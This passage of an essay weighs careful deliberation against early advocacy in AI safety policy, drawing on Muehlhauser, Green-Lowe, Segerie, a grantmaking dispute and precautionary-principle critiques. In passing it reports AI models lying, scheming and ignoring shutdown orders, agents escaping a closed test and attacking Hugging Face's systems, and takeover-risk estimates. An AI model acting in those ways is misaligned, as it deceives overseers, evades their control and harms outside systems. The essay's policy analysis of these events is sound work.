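Two years later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed measures that he thought would reduce existential risk on balance. Several concerned hardware: security features on advanced chips, a register of where the chips are, licences for anyone assembling very large numbers of them, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly. For the most capable models, he wanted licences, export controls, protection against theft, and safety tests that included an outside auditor. He also favoured compulsory incident reports, clearer liability for harm, public money for research on safety and information security, and an antitrust exemption so that companies could cooperate on safety.

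It's hard to tell how much of this came from deliberation. He wrote only that a lot had changed since 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before, and people were asking him for policy ideas. He also cited a survey in which half of the AI experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey gives a reason to do something, but it doesn't help anyone choose between twelve policies.

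He said that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do net harm even if his general picture was right, and that the post shouldn't convince anyone. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares.

A footnote contains the clearest example of analysis changing someone's mind about whether a policy helps or harms. A year earlier he had weakly favoured government subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. After reading recent analyses, he weakly expected the subsidies to do harm, because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind back. He had learned something, but not much. Suppose a policy gains 100 if it helps and loses 100 if it harms, and a year of study lowers the estimated chance that it helps from 55% to 45%. The decision flips, but the study avoids an expected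 loss of only 10.

Publishing tentative ideas can itself be a high-profile action when the person doing it controls a large budget. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted the tentative list the same month, bringing it to a wider public. One critic said that the chip requirements would create a complete surveillance society, and that merely proposing them would hurt effective altruism's reputation.

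Some of the ideas, including incident reports and mandatory safety evaluations, have since become law in California or the EU, so the list was close to what legislators would accept. Nobody yet knows whether the measures reduce the risk.

### What 17 experts regretted

Muehlhauser's account could reflect only the people he talked to, but McLean (2024) also found the field divided. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

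McLean also asked about the community's mistakes. There was no consensus, but several complaints came up most often:

- It had put people off by pushing weird or extreme views.
- It had called for a pause in AI development that was unhelpful.
- It had supported the leading AI companies and so fed the race between them.
- It had historically ignored policy as a route to safety.
- It had been too insular, had relied too much on theoretical arguments, and had lacked independent thought.

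People who fear haste can cite the complaints about extreme views, the pause and the companies, while people who fear delay can cite the neglect of policy. The complaints about theory and independent thought weaken the asymmetry argument most, because they concern the quality of the deliberation. If the community spent its years of deliberation on abstract arguments that few members questioned, more years of the same would not have improved its judgement much.

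The interviews can't show which mistakes did the most harm. McLean didn't choose the participants to be representative, and all of them were at least somewhat persuaded that AI could be an existential risk. Many criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from the institute was available for an interview. An expert who didn't mention a mistake might still have agreed that it was one. A handful of participants disagreed with the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would help.

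### Green-Lowe's case for acting now

Green-Lowe wrote in 2025, while the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, that radical uncertainty was no longer a respectable position. He thought even the tentative support Muehlhauser had given in 2023 was out of date. He argued that researchers understood why training tends to give AI systems goals their makers didn't choose, and that in experiments they had caught models lying, scheming and ignoring orders to shut down. Nobody knew whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027, 2037 or 2047, but he thought some regulation was warranted whichever date was right.

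His basic demand was only that a company check with somebody else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost billions to build. He estimated that a strict version would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He valued a life at $1 million, so a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion.

The trillion-dollar estimate assumes that the rule doesn't also cause disasters. If it had a 0.04% chance of causing an equally large one, perhaps by letting a careless foreign rival take the lead, the net benefit would fall to $600 billion, still far more than the cost. If the chance were above 0.1%, the rule would do more harm than good, however little it cost. Green-Lowe responds to the usual arguments that a rule could backfire. For example, he doubts that AI companies would move abroad to avoid an audit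 when they already pay a great deal to stay in expensive cities. His answers are persuasive for an audit or a whistleblower law, because it is hard to describe a plausible route from either to a catastrophe. They are much weaker for licensing or a ban, though his minimum doesn't require those. We may therefore know enough to adopt some policies but not others.

His argument about timing is stronger than his argument about knowledge. Even a bill with massive support in May 2025 would probably not have produced working regulations before October 2027, because Congress, the new agency and the companies each need time. The support didn't exist, and he guessed that building it would take about three years, which moved the date to 2030. By that estimate, it takes about five years to get from the start of advocacy to working regulations. If crunch time began in 2025, the earliest date Muehlhauser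 thought likely, advocates would have had to start in about 2020, before Muehlhauser reported that hardly anyone agreed on what to ask for.

Green-Lowe also doubts that waiting makes the question easier. Legislators can wait a few years for most technologies to settle down, but he expects AI to keep changing faster, with each new wave arriving before anyone has absorbed the last. If he's right, researchers who study a policy for five years may produce a better answer to an outdated question, and the worked example overstates how much accuracy longer research adds.

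### Three researchers for every advocate

Critics of deliberation object partly to how the field is staffed. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate and says the ratio is backwards. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor is very useful to a thousand carpenters, but if the crew is only two people, both should be hammering. A paper that lists the risks of open models helps only if somebody uses it to improve a proposal, somebody else drafts the bill, and an advocate shows the bill to a politician who votes for it.

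The comparison works when everyone agrees that the houses should be built. When it is uncertain whether a policy helps or harms, a researcher can do more than make the carpenters more efficient, because she may also find that the policy is harmful. Green-Lowe could reply that very little governance research looks for such harms. He complains that most of it doesn't discuss any particular law, and such work can't show that a law is harmful.

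He used LinkedIn and the public websites of US organisations to sort people into researchers and advocates by job title, splitting managers' time between the two groups. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and people who oppose any governance of AI. He kept the list of names private but offered to show it to people with a good reason.

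He didn't count his own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Adding them as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. He also didn't count the 22 people at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and adding them as researchers raises the ratio to 4.0. When he allowed for researchers doing some advocacy themselves, he got about 2.8. Researchers clearly outnumbered advocates whichever choices one makes, but that doesn't establish what the right ratio is.

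*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also gives a ratio of 3.6 researchers to one advocate, but that figure comes from Green-Lowe's count. Segerie would like one advocate for each researcher, or even three. On Green-Lowe's figures, about 73 researchers would have to move into advocacy to reach one to one. Both men ran groups that spent much of their time meeting officials, so both were arguing for more money for the kind of work they did.

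### How little officials have heard

Segerie argues that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. He thinks most of the hundred to a thousand most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that this is the main reason they aren't worried. He cites several counts as evidence.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The count covers only one year, before the AI Act became law, and does not record what anyone said. But it suggests that officials were hearing mostly from companies while researchers were writing papers.

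The figure of 40 members of Congress (7%) on record about AGI or loss of control comes from a tracker run by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In a later comment, Segerie gave the exact number as 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. He says it doubles roughly every five and a half months. But growing from a handful, say five, to 40 in three and a half years means doubling about every 14 months, so the faster rate can describe only part of the period. Discussing the subject also takes little commitment, and by his own count only about three members push for safety even when doing so hurts them.

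In a third count, Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader objected that people can describe a danger without using that word, had Anthropic's Claude check every submission, and found 108 that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie rechecked, concluded that only about nine framed the danger in terms of extinction or the disempowerment of humanity, and added a correction. His narrower claim held up, but the original count had made the submitters look more ignorant than they were, an error that favored his argument.

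His evidence that people already know what to do is better. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score in 2024, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 59%. Experts have long recommended that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the ingredients of a pathogen. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but Congress still hasn't made it compulsory. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, says companies could remove much of the risk from misaligned AI by doing about 40 fairly easy things.

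One commenter doubted that existing practices would be enough, and another recalled that Shlegeris had meant only systems near human level. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. But he argues that people can find out whether the easy measures are enough only by carrying them out, because incident reports and outside tests provide evidence of when stronger measures are necessary. If so, people have to act to learn some of what the asymmetry argument says they should learn first.

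### How much would political will buy?

To show what is at stake, Segerie uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood and one of the people McLean interviewed. Greenblatt imagined several levels of effort. At the lowest, Plan D, the world is much as it is now, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. At the highest, Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI down. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. In later work he raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which reduced the gap from 38 percentage points to 26.

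Nobody has observed the world both with and without a treaty, so these numbers are one informed person's judgements. Segerie says that the exact numbers aren't the point and that he trusts Greenblatt because of Greenblatt's record in forecasting AI progress. But that record is of predicting what AI can do, which is different from predicting what treaties achieve.

Greenblatt's estimates can still be used to calculate the value of persuasion. A campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would lower the risk of takeover by 0.38 points on the old figures and 0.26 on the new ones. One that lowered the chance by a point, perhaps by making a treaty look like one party's project, would raise the risk by the same amount. But the estimates can't be used to predict whether a given campaign would make Plan A more likely.

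The later figure goes with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The scenario depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. If working out the details changed his mind, deliberation made the best plan look almost three times as dangerous as before, but still much safer than the present course.

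### What the funder does now

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 to reflect a growing number of donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million and 226 grants for AI safety that year and an expected $1 billion in 2026. In 2021 Muehlhauser couldn't find enough things worth funding, but by 2026 his colleagues were short of people to judge the grants. They write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they have shifted towards seeking out people to fill critical gaps as they have come to expect powerful AI sooner, and that they closed an open call for proposals because it took too much staff time.

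Green-Lowe had complained that academic researchers made up most of the staff at the main funders, and asked them to hire people who knew politics. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (July 2026) announced a hire close to what she had asked for. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He took over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, who had helped recruit him and whose team now focuses on AI governance and international policy. Watney wants philanthropy to supply both carefully checked policy ideas and people who can argue sensibly about them, an aim that both researchers and advocates could accept.

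Coefficient Giving still pays for deliberation. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists strategic analysis among the six subjects of the funder's latest call for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026. But the funder's newest programme, *Project Tailwind*, invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, for technical safety and the infrastructure around it. This is action, but not the kind Green-Lowe and Segerie mean. None of these totals separates advocacy from research, so they can't show whether either man has won the argument.

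Cari Tuna, who co-founded the organisation, has described the harm of waiting in another field. She told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that her staff identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but then moved slowly, partly to wait for more data and research. Lead damages children's brains permanently, and she said those were years "we can't get back". Her regret seems justified, but the uncertainty was about how much good the money would do, since nobody doubted that less lead would be better for children. With an AI law, the doubt may be about whether it would do any good at all, and her lesson would then apply only to measures that are already clearly beneficial.

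Grantmakers' open questions have also changed. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists questions for an October 2026 strategy summit, starting with the chance that the leading AI companies will lose most of their value within two years. Chen suspects that much of the money for AI safety depends on the same companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also ties the next wave of funding to AI companies selling shares to the public. Waiting can therefore lose an option even if the deadline doesn't get shorter, because the money to use it may be gone.

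### Waiting for a warning

A more patient version of the asymmetry argument is that advocates should save their effort until something alarming happens. Aviation rules followed crashes, and much nuclear regulation followed the accident at Three Mile Island. A clear warning would give officials a reason to act and might show which measures are necessary.

Segerie rejected this in the summer of 2026. He expected no sufficiently convincing warning before it was too late, partly because experts had disagreed about earlier ones and officials had shown little concern about Mythos. He conceded that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have done more for awareness of cyberattacks than all campaign groups combined. But the resulting executive order nearly failed and didn't address biological weapons or loss of control.

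His prediction was soon tested. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Redwood Research, which Stan says depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, also investigated. Research money therefore helped establish what had happened, which matters if a warning has to be clear before anyone acts on it.

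Congress reacted quickly. On 23 July Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the breach, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended FRONTIER Act. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, attributes the speed to a premeditated campaign by effective altruists. Its evidence is mostly shared employers, donors and political contributions, which show that the people involved move in the same circles. A simpler explanation is that the ideas already existed. Obernolte's draft dated from June, and a means of rapid shutdown had been on Muehlhauser's list for three years. Still, being ready invites this accusation, since people who have prepared for a crisis can look as if they wanted one.

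Lawmakers' interest grew after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a public warning. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes a magazine's account that Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to see one representative and met at least six. They asked him how much time was left and what to do. According to the pollster David Shor, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Another representative, Greg Casar, had taken the risk seriously before the breach because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His case supports Segerie's claim that an event persuades people who already know what it would mean.

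Laws have been slower, and by the end of November Congress had passed neither bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down, and he thinks 60 senators might support a bill. But Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin doubts that Congress could override a veto without making the bill nearly useless. He expects more from narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft. So Segerie was too pessimistic about whether a warning would get attention, but mostly right that attention wouldn't be enough.

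Waiting for a warning and preparing for one are different strategies. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a clear warning in time. With years of preparation, advocates have a 50% chance of getting a good law after a warning and a 10% chance without one. Without preparation, those chances are 20% and zero. Preparation then raises the overall chance of a good law from 12% to 34%, or from 4% to 18% if a clear warning is only 20% likely. These figures are guesses, but a group that plans to rely on a warning still has to do most of its work before the warning comes.

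## Does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also support conclusions that are clearly wrong. Suppose someone argues that nobody should have surgery because surgeons sometimes kill patients. The premise is true, but the same reasoning would rule out riding in an ambulance or taking any drug with side effects, so the argument must be flawed even if we can't yet say how. The usual fix is to add a condition, in this case that the operation is more dangerous than the illness. This makes the argument much better, but it then rules out far fewer operations.

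Critics say the asymmetry argument proves too much in its loosest form, which is that people should think longer before taking any step that is hard to undo and might do harm. Most steps anyone might take on a new technology fit that description. Defenders can add conditions, but each one exempts more actions from the argument.

### It would rule out everything, including research

The best-known objection of this kind concerns the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law that governments should guard against possible harms before anyone has proved them. A strong version, which a group of environmentalists and scientists agreed on at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) calls the principle incoherent and potentially paralysing, because there are risks on all sides.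 His earlier *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) explains that regulating an activity creates risks, and so does leaving it alone or doing anything in between. Taken literally, the principle therefore rules out every option, including inaction.

The same problem arises with AI. A law might hand the lead to careless companies, which is a reason to wait, but waiting might let a company release a dangerous system, which is a reason to legislate. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. People who make the asymmetry argument also start from uncertainty and irreversible harm, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they focus on the harm the response might do rather than the harm from the technology.

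The argument also applies to strategy research. 80,000 Hours points out that in a young field any paper may be somebody's introduction to the subject, and that many mediocre papers can put off the most promising students. Some publications have larger effects: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founders of OpenAI, and one critic thought that Muehlhauser did damage by proposing chip rules. If people may not take any visible step whose effects they can't predict or undo, they may not publish essays recommending strategy research either.

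The best reply is that some steps rule out far more later options than others. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein notes that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards, so the word needs a definition. It can refer to a loss of flexibility or to the loss of something unique. The asymmetry argument depends on the first meaning. Someone who publishes a bad paper can correct it and still do almost anything else she could have done before, though she can't take back an idea that has inspired a reader. Someone who founds a frontier lab acquires investors, employees and competitors, who all influence what happens next. A rule against steps that destroy a lot of flexibility would allow most papers and forbid some labs.

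But waiting can destroy flexibility too. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, though he adds that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides. For catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he suggests in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005) that regulators compare the worst result of each policy and choose the policy that rules out the worst of them. This doesn't help much with AI, because a bad law and no law have the same worst result, which is that somebody builds a system nobody can control. Defenders who want to escape the charge therefore can't rely on a general rule in favour of waiting and have to estimate how likely harm is on each side.

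### It never reaches a point of enough thought

People can always learn a little more about a hard question, so if the possibility of learning more is a reason to wait now, it will always be a reason to wait.

Defenders answer that the value of waiting depends on how much people learn compared with what they lose. Suppose a plan is worth 20 if a group carries it out now. One year of research would raise its value by 50%, a second year by 20%, a third by 10%, and each later year by 5%. Each year there is also a 15% chance that it becomes too late to act and the plan becomes worthless.

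| Years of research | Value of the plan if the window is open | Chance that it is open | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 85% | 25.5 |
| 2 | 36 | 72% | 26.0 |
| 3 | 39.6 | 61% | 24.3 |
| 4 | 41.6 | 52% | 21.7 |
| 5 | 43.7 | 44% | 19.4 |

The group should stop researching after two years. Another year is worthwhile only if it improves the plan by more than 1/0.85 − 1, or about 18%, to offset the 15% risk of losing the chance to act. A group that asks only whether more research would improve the plan will always answer yes, and by the fifth year it will be worse off than if it had done no research.

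The argument allows deliberation to end, but only for people who estimate the harm from delay, and its defenders rarely publish such estimates. 80,000 Hours comes closest. It generally advises people to work in an area for at least one to three years before leading high-stakes projects, and longer if the subject is complicated. It makes an exception for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help had no time to train for a year. That is a sensible limit for someone starting a career, but there is no equivalent for a whole field.

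Muehlhauser explained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that Open Philanthropy didn't need experts to agree before it committed large amounts of money to a goal. It needed only enough clarity of its own, though he didn't define "enough". He also warned that many of the most important decisions might come before the "crunch time" he was telling people to prepare for, and might be hard to recognise far in advance. A group that plans to deliberate until the decisive moment may therefore miss it.

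Others propose to learn from policies already in force. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which recommends governing AI by experiment and frequent revision, considers the objection that this could end in policy paralysis or endless pilot programmes. It replies that trials improve a government's ability to decide, and cites South Korea's response to the pandemic, which officials adjusted as data came in. But health officials can see within weeks whether infections are falling. A government that requires safety plans may learn quickly whether companies write them, but may never learn whether the plans prevented a catastrophe.

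*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by academics whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047, takes a similar view. It compares AI with the internet, consumer products and energy, and concludes that policymakers often have to act under uncertainty. It recommends acting when policy windows open and choosing measures that reveal information, such as transparency rules and outside audits. Deliberation then continues after the law passes, which avoids the problem of deciding when to stop. This approach works for measures that produce information and can be changed in response to it, but not for a step such as founding a lab.

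### It counts visible failures and overlooks invisible losses

The founding of OpenAI and the attack on Altman's house are easy to cite as harms of acting, but nobody can point to the law that no one drafted in 2018 or name the people it would have saved. A person who compares the two records will therefore see disasters caused by action and none caused by delay.

Sunstein attributes the appeal of the precautionary principle to mistakes of this kind. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a step that makes things worse bothers them more than a missed benefit. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why air travel gets much public attention and heat waves get little. And they tend to look at one part of a problem, so they miss the risks their precautions create.

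Suppose a funder is considering ten projects. Nine would each do 10 units of good, and one would do 50 units of harm. Funding all ten does 40 units of good overall, but everyone will remember the disaster. Rejecting all ten leaves the funder with no failures on record and the world 40 units worse off. If the bad project would do 100 units of harm instead, funding all ten would do 10 units of harm overall, and the funder would be right to reject them. We can't determine which case we are in from a list of past disasters.

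The defenders can answer that many of the harms of acting are invisible too. An organisation may never learn that it discouraged a better one from starting. 80,000 Hours suspects that the benefits of growing quickly, such as more staff and money, are easier to see than the harms to the rest of the field, so people are more likely to overestimate the value of growth than to underestimate it.

Both sides seem to be right, but about different people. A founder sees her staff and their work, but not the project she crowded out. A grantmaker is blamed when a grantee causes a scandal, but not for an application he turned down. We should therefore expect founders to act too readily and funders to be too cautious. If so, warnings about backfire are more useful to someone with a billion dollars and a plan for a lab than to the committee of a small charitable fund. Some people also think that causing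 harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it. That would justify giving backfires extra weight, but it wouldn't show that early action does more harm.

### It would have blocked steps that turned out well

By its own standards, 80,000 Hours perhaps should not have started when it did. Its founders entered a small field with no settled reputation and gave advice they were unsure about. They admit that they hired too quickly and put marketing ahead of finding out whether people wanted what they offered. They are fairly relaxed about these mistakes, because most slowed them down without permanently damaging the field.

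The microbiologists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 took a risk too, since legislators might have panicked and banned the work. People now cite the episode as a model of responsible science. Although SB 1047 failed, both sides learned from the fight over it that they could accept rules on openness, which became law a year later. A strict rule of waiting until the effects were clear would have stopped all three.

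One reply is that any cautious rule will block some good steps, so we should judge the rule by its results across all cases, including forgotten ones in which a bold idea failed. That is fair, but nobody has collected all the cases, so the reply doesn't show that the rule would do well.

A better reply is that a more careful rule would have allowed much of what happened. The microbiologists could lift their pause whenever they liked, and did so within a year, and a failed bill binds nobody. 80,000 Hours could have given career advice to a few hundred people while putting off the newspaper interviews that tied it to earning to give. On this view, the examples count against a rule that treats every visible step alike, but not against one that singles out the parts of a plan that are hard to undo.

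### How far the defenders meant it to go

The people who wrote most carefully about accidental harm did not want to stop everyone from acting. One of 80,000 Hours' biggest worries about its own article was that it would discourage people from starting valuable projects, so it stressed that the risks are concentrated in certain fields and that avoiding them "doesn't mean sticking to 'sure things'". It also accepted that anyone who wants a large effect has to take some bets against conventional wisdom, and that it is bad when qualified people notice a gap and wait for somebody better.

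Two speakers on the same subject at a 2018 effective altruism conference in London were just as worried about it. They had noticed that people tend to hear any discussion of accidental harm as either "do projects" or "don't do projects", and said they meant neither. They told the audience that anyone who had listened and still thought they could work well with others should probably go ahead.

These caveats are sincere but may not work. 80,000 Hours expects the advice to have most effect on cautious people, who need it least. Suppose five careful groups and five careless ones are thinking of starting AI policy organisations, and a warning puts off three of the careful groups and one of the careless. Four of the six organisations that start are then careless. The warning has prevented one careless organisation, but officials who meet somebody from the field are now more likely to meet a careless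 person. Advice to particular groups about their plans is therefore probably better than general warnings.

### The dispute over the Long-Term Future Fund

The clearest public argument about whether caution had gone too far took place in August 2022 and concerned the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker that supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Samuel Hilton (2022) complained that the fund invited policy projects to apply and then almost never funded them. He had received one of the rare policy grants himself, in 2019, for work with a group in the British Parliament concerned with future generations.

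The fund also rejected five other applicants Hilton knew of, all of whom looked competent to him: an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start think tanks and one that planned a mass campaign. Applicants told him that the fund had mentioned serious risks but could not explain them, or that an anonymous adviser had vetoed the project. Some heard that the fund was afraid they would succeed and then be hard to shut down. He admitted that this evidence was circumstantial. He worried most that funders were not considering the risks of turning projects down. Money can make a project safer, for example by paying for someone good at communications, and turning one down can mean missing a chance to influence policy, as during the pandemic. He feared that funding thinkers more readily than doers would create a movement that only did research.

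The fund's head, Asya Bergal, largely confirmed the facts and defended the policy. She said the fund regularly supported research on policy but set a "much higher" bar for projects that deal with policymakers. She could think of three grants for such projects in the previous year. The fund's payout report lists 327 grants of all kinds between January 2022 and April 2023. The published record probably understates policy work, though, because nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publicise their grants, and the fund often passed good applications to private donors.

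Bergal gave four ways policy projects could do harm. They might promote bad policies, make an issue partisan, or give officials the impression that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic or incompetent. They might also take up the available space, so that later groups felt they had to work through them. Habryka, also a manager of the fund, was more sceptical. He doubted that policy work had achieved anything for the long-term future, and thought people inside government found it hard to think clearly. He said he asked alignment researchers the same types of question, but framed them a little more optimistically. He had more hope that some of their research would work, and saw less risk of harm from a bad alignment project than from a bad policy project.

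Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several funders in the movement, disputed Bergal's points. He argued that bad policies rarely become law because so many other people are trying to influence the result. Party campaigns make issues partisan far more often than policy work does, he said, and even the riskiest recent example, Carrick Flynn's run for Congress that year, had done no visible harm. Flynn ran on themes from effective altruism, with money from two of the largest Democratic donors, and lost the primary without turning the subject into a party issue. Moss also argued that incompetent advocates get nowhere and that one more group barely adds to the hundreds already lobbying officials. He accepted that the risks were real but said that funders assessed them by general impression and "almost never" assessed the risks of not acting. He thought they were replacing analysis with an extreme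 version of the precautionary principle.

Moss thought the movement's reputation was fairly safe because it had credible allies, including several billionaires. But three months later FTX collapsed, and Bankman-Fried, one of the best known of them, became the movement's greatest embarrassment. Hilton had said that money from FTX might already have solved the funding shortage.

Bergal then conceded that harmful policies and partisanship were very unlikely results of most grants. She still thought clumsy advocates could take up an official's attention and leave a bad impression whether or not they succeeded, and she said she had seen other projects crowded out. But she rejected applications mainly because they had little upside, since the policies they asked for didn't seem very good. That reason doesn't prove too much, because it is an ordinary judgement about benefits and wouldn't apply to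 a better proposal.

Hilton replied that there were plenty of proposals, citing a database of more than 250 policies for reducing existential risk. He also thought that British AI policy had very little chance of reducing that risk at the time, because it was so far outside normal politics. On that point he was closer to Bergal than their quarrel suggested. Her doubt about the proposals was reasonable in 2022, but it is less so now that advocates have helped shape rules on safety plans and incident reports enacted in California and the EU.

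The fund's decision process also mattered. Hilton feared that the fund might consult several outside experts and let any of them block a grant. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, two experts will block 19% of good projects. One of the managers answered that they rarely asked more than one or two experts, but granted that they might ask more about policy grants and that a negative opinion usually ended the matter. For most other grants, one enthusiastic manager was enough. The fund therefore made it easier for doubtful research projects to get grants and harder for good advocacy projects, which could produce a large gap between the two even if the projects were equally good.

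### A narrower version

A version of the asymmetry argument that survives the four charges has to give up the general preference for waiting. It would object to a step only if all of these are true:

1. The step is hard to reverse, in the sense that it removes choices people would otherwise have later.
2. It affects other people who disagree, including informed people who expect it to do serious harm.
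3. The group can still take it later, at something close to its present value.
4. The decision turns on a question that somebody can answer in time.

The requirement about disagreement comes from the unilateralist's curse. If informed people don't object, the group has less reason to think it has misjudged the step, and it isn't imposing its judgement on anyone. The requirements about availability and learning come from the economics of waiting. The phrase "close to its present value" is included because harm can build up while a step remains available.

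If a step fails one of the conditions, the argument gives no reason to delay it, though the step may still be a bad idea. For example, if a campaign is harmful and nobody could learn anything more about it, there is reason to reject it but not to delay it.

The table applies the conditions to six kinds of step. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Step | Hard to reverse? | Affects people who disagree? | Still available later? | Something to learn in time? | Does the argument object? |
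|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding a frontier lab | Yes | Yes | Yes for OpenAI in 2015, less so as costs rise | Partly: critics' objections within weeks, the technical questions much more slowly | Yes, long enough to hear the critics |
| Open letter | Partly: headlines fade, first impressions last | Yes | Usually, though news events help | Yes: how readers react to the wording | Only to publishing an untested draft |
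| Briefing legislators | Rarely | Sometimes | Not once the bill is settled | Mostly by doing it | No |
| Broad statute | Partly: amendments are possible, but agencies and definitions tend to stay | Yes | Uncertain: majorities change | Some: whether standards are ready, how companies respond | To the parts that are hardest to change |
| Statute with an expiry date | Less | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, and the statute produces the evidence | Rarely |
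| Publishing a strategy paper | Rarely, unless it spreads a dangerous idea | Sometimes | Yes | Yes: a few reviewers can check it | No, after review |

Only the lab meets all four conditions at all clearly, and the delay that the argument supports is short.

The entry for broad statutes applies to laws that prevent AI regulation as well as laws that impose it. The hardest parts of a law to change include its definition of covered systems and any ban on other governments acting. A permanent federal law that stopped states from regulating AI would meet the first two conditions at least as well as a licensing law would, so people who use the argument against one should be ready to use it against the other.

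An expiry date is an easy but incomplete substitute for waiting. The law lapses unless legislators decide that it has worked. Companies still spend money on compliance, though, and supporters may keep the law in place, as they have by repeatedly renewing surveillance powers that Congress first passed for a limited period. But renewal at least requires a vote, and legislators will know more by then.

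### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Even a group that accepts the four conditions can keep finding reasons for another year of research, because the estimates it needs are guesses, and guesses can drift towards whatever the group prefers. To guard against this, the group can write down, before the research starts, the step it is considering, the question that might change the decision, the evidence that would count as an answer, and a deadline. It can also write down what it will do if the question is still open by then.

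That default makes most of the difference, because without it an unclear result leads to more research, and most results are unclear. Suppose a group favours a law requiring outside audits but worries that companies would move abroad. It gives itself nine months to interview companies and look at what happened after similar laws. If it finds good evidence that companies would leave, it drops the plan. Otherwise, it begins campaigning when the nine months are up. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein separates strong from weak precaution, and the strong version shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to act. In this example, the deadline and default leave the burden there for nine months, then move it to whoever wants to wait.

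Groups can work out when to start a campaign by counting backwards from the date the rules must be working. Green-Lowe estimates that it takes about five years to get from the start of a campaign to working regulations. A group that thinks the rules must be working by 2033 would have to start by 2028, and it can spend the time until then on research. A group that thinks they must be working by 2031 is already late and has to do any further study during the campaign.

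Sometimes an event makes a better signal than a date. A group might decide to publish its draft bill as soon as a congressional committee schedules a hearing on AI, or to oppose a company's next model if outside testers find that it can get out of a closed test. People have to be able to recognise the event when it happens, so "a hearing on the bill" is a much better choice than "a clear warning". Vague signals lead to quarrels like the one over whether Anthropic had caught a model deceiving its trainers.

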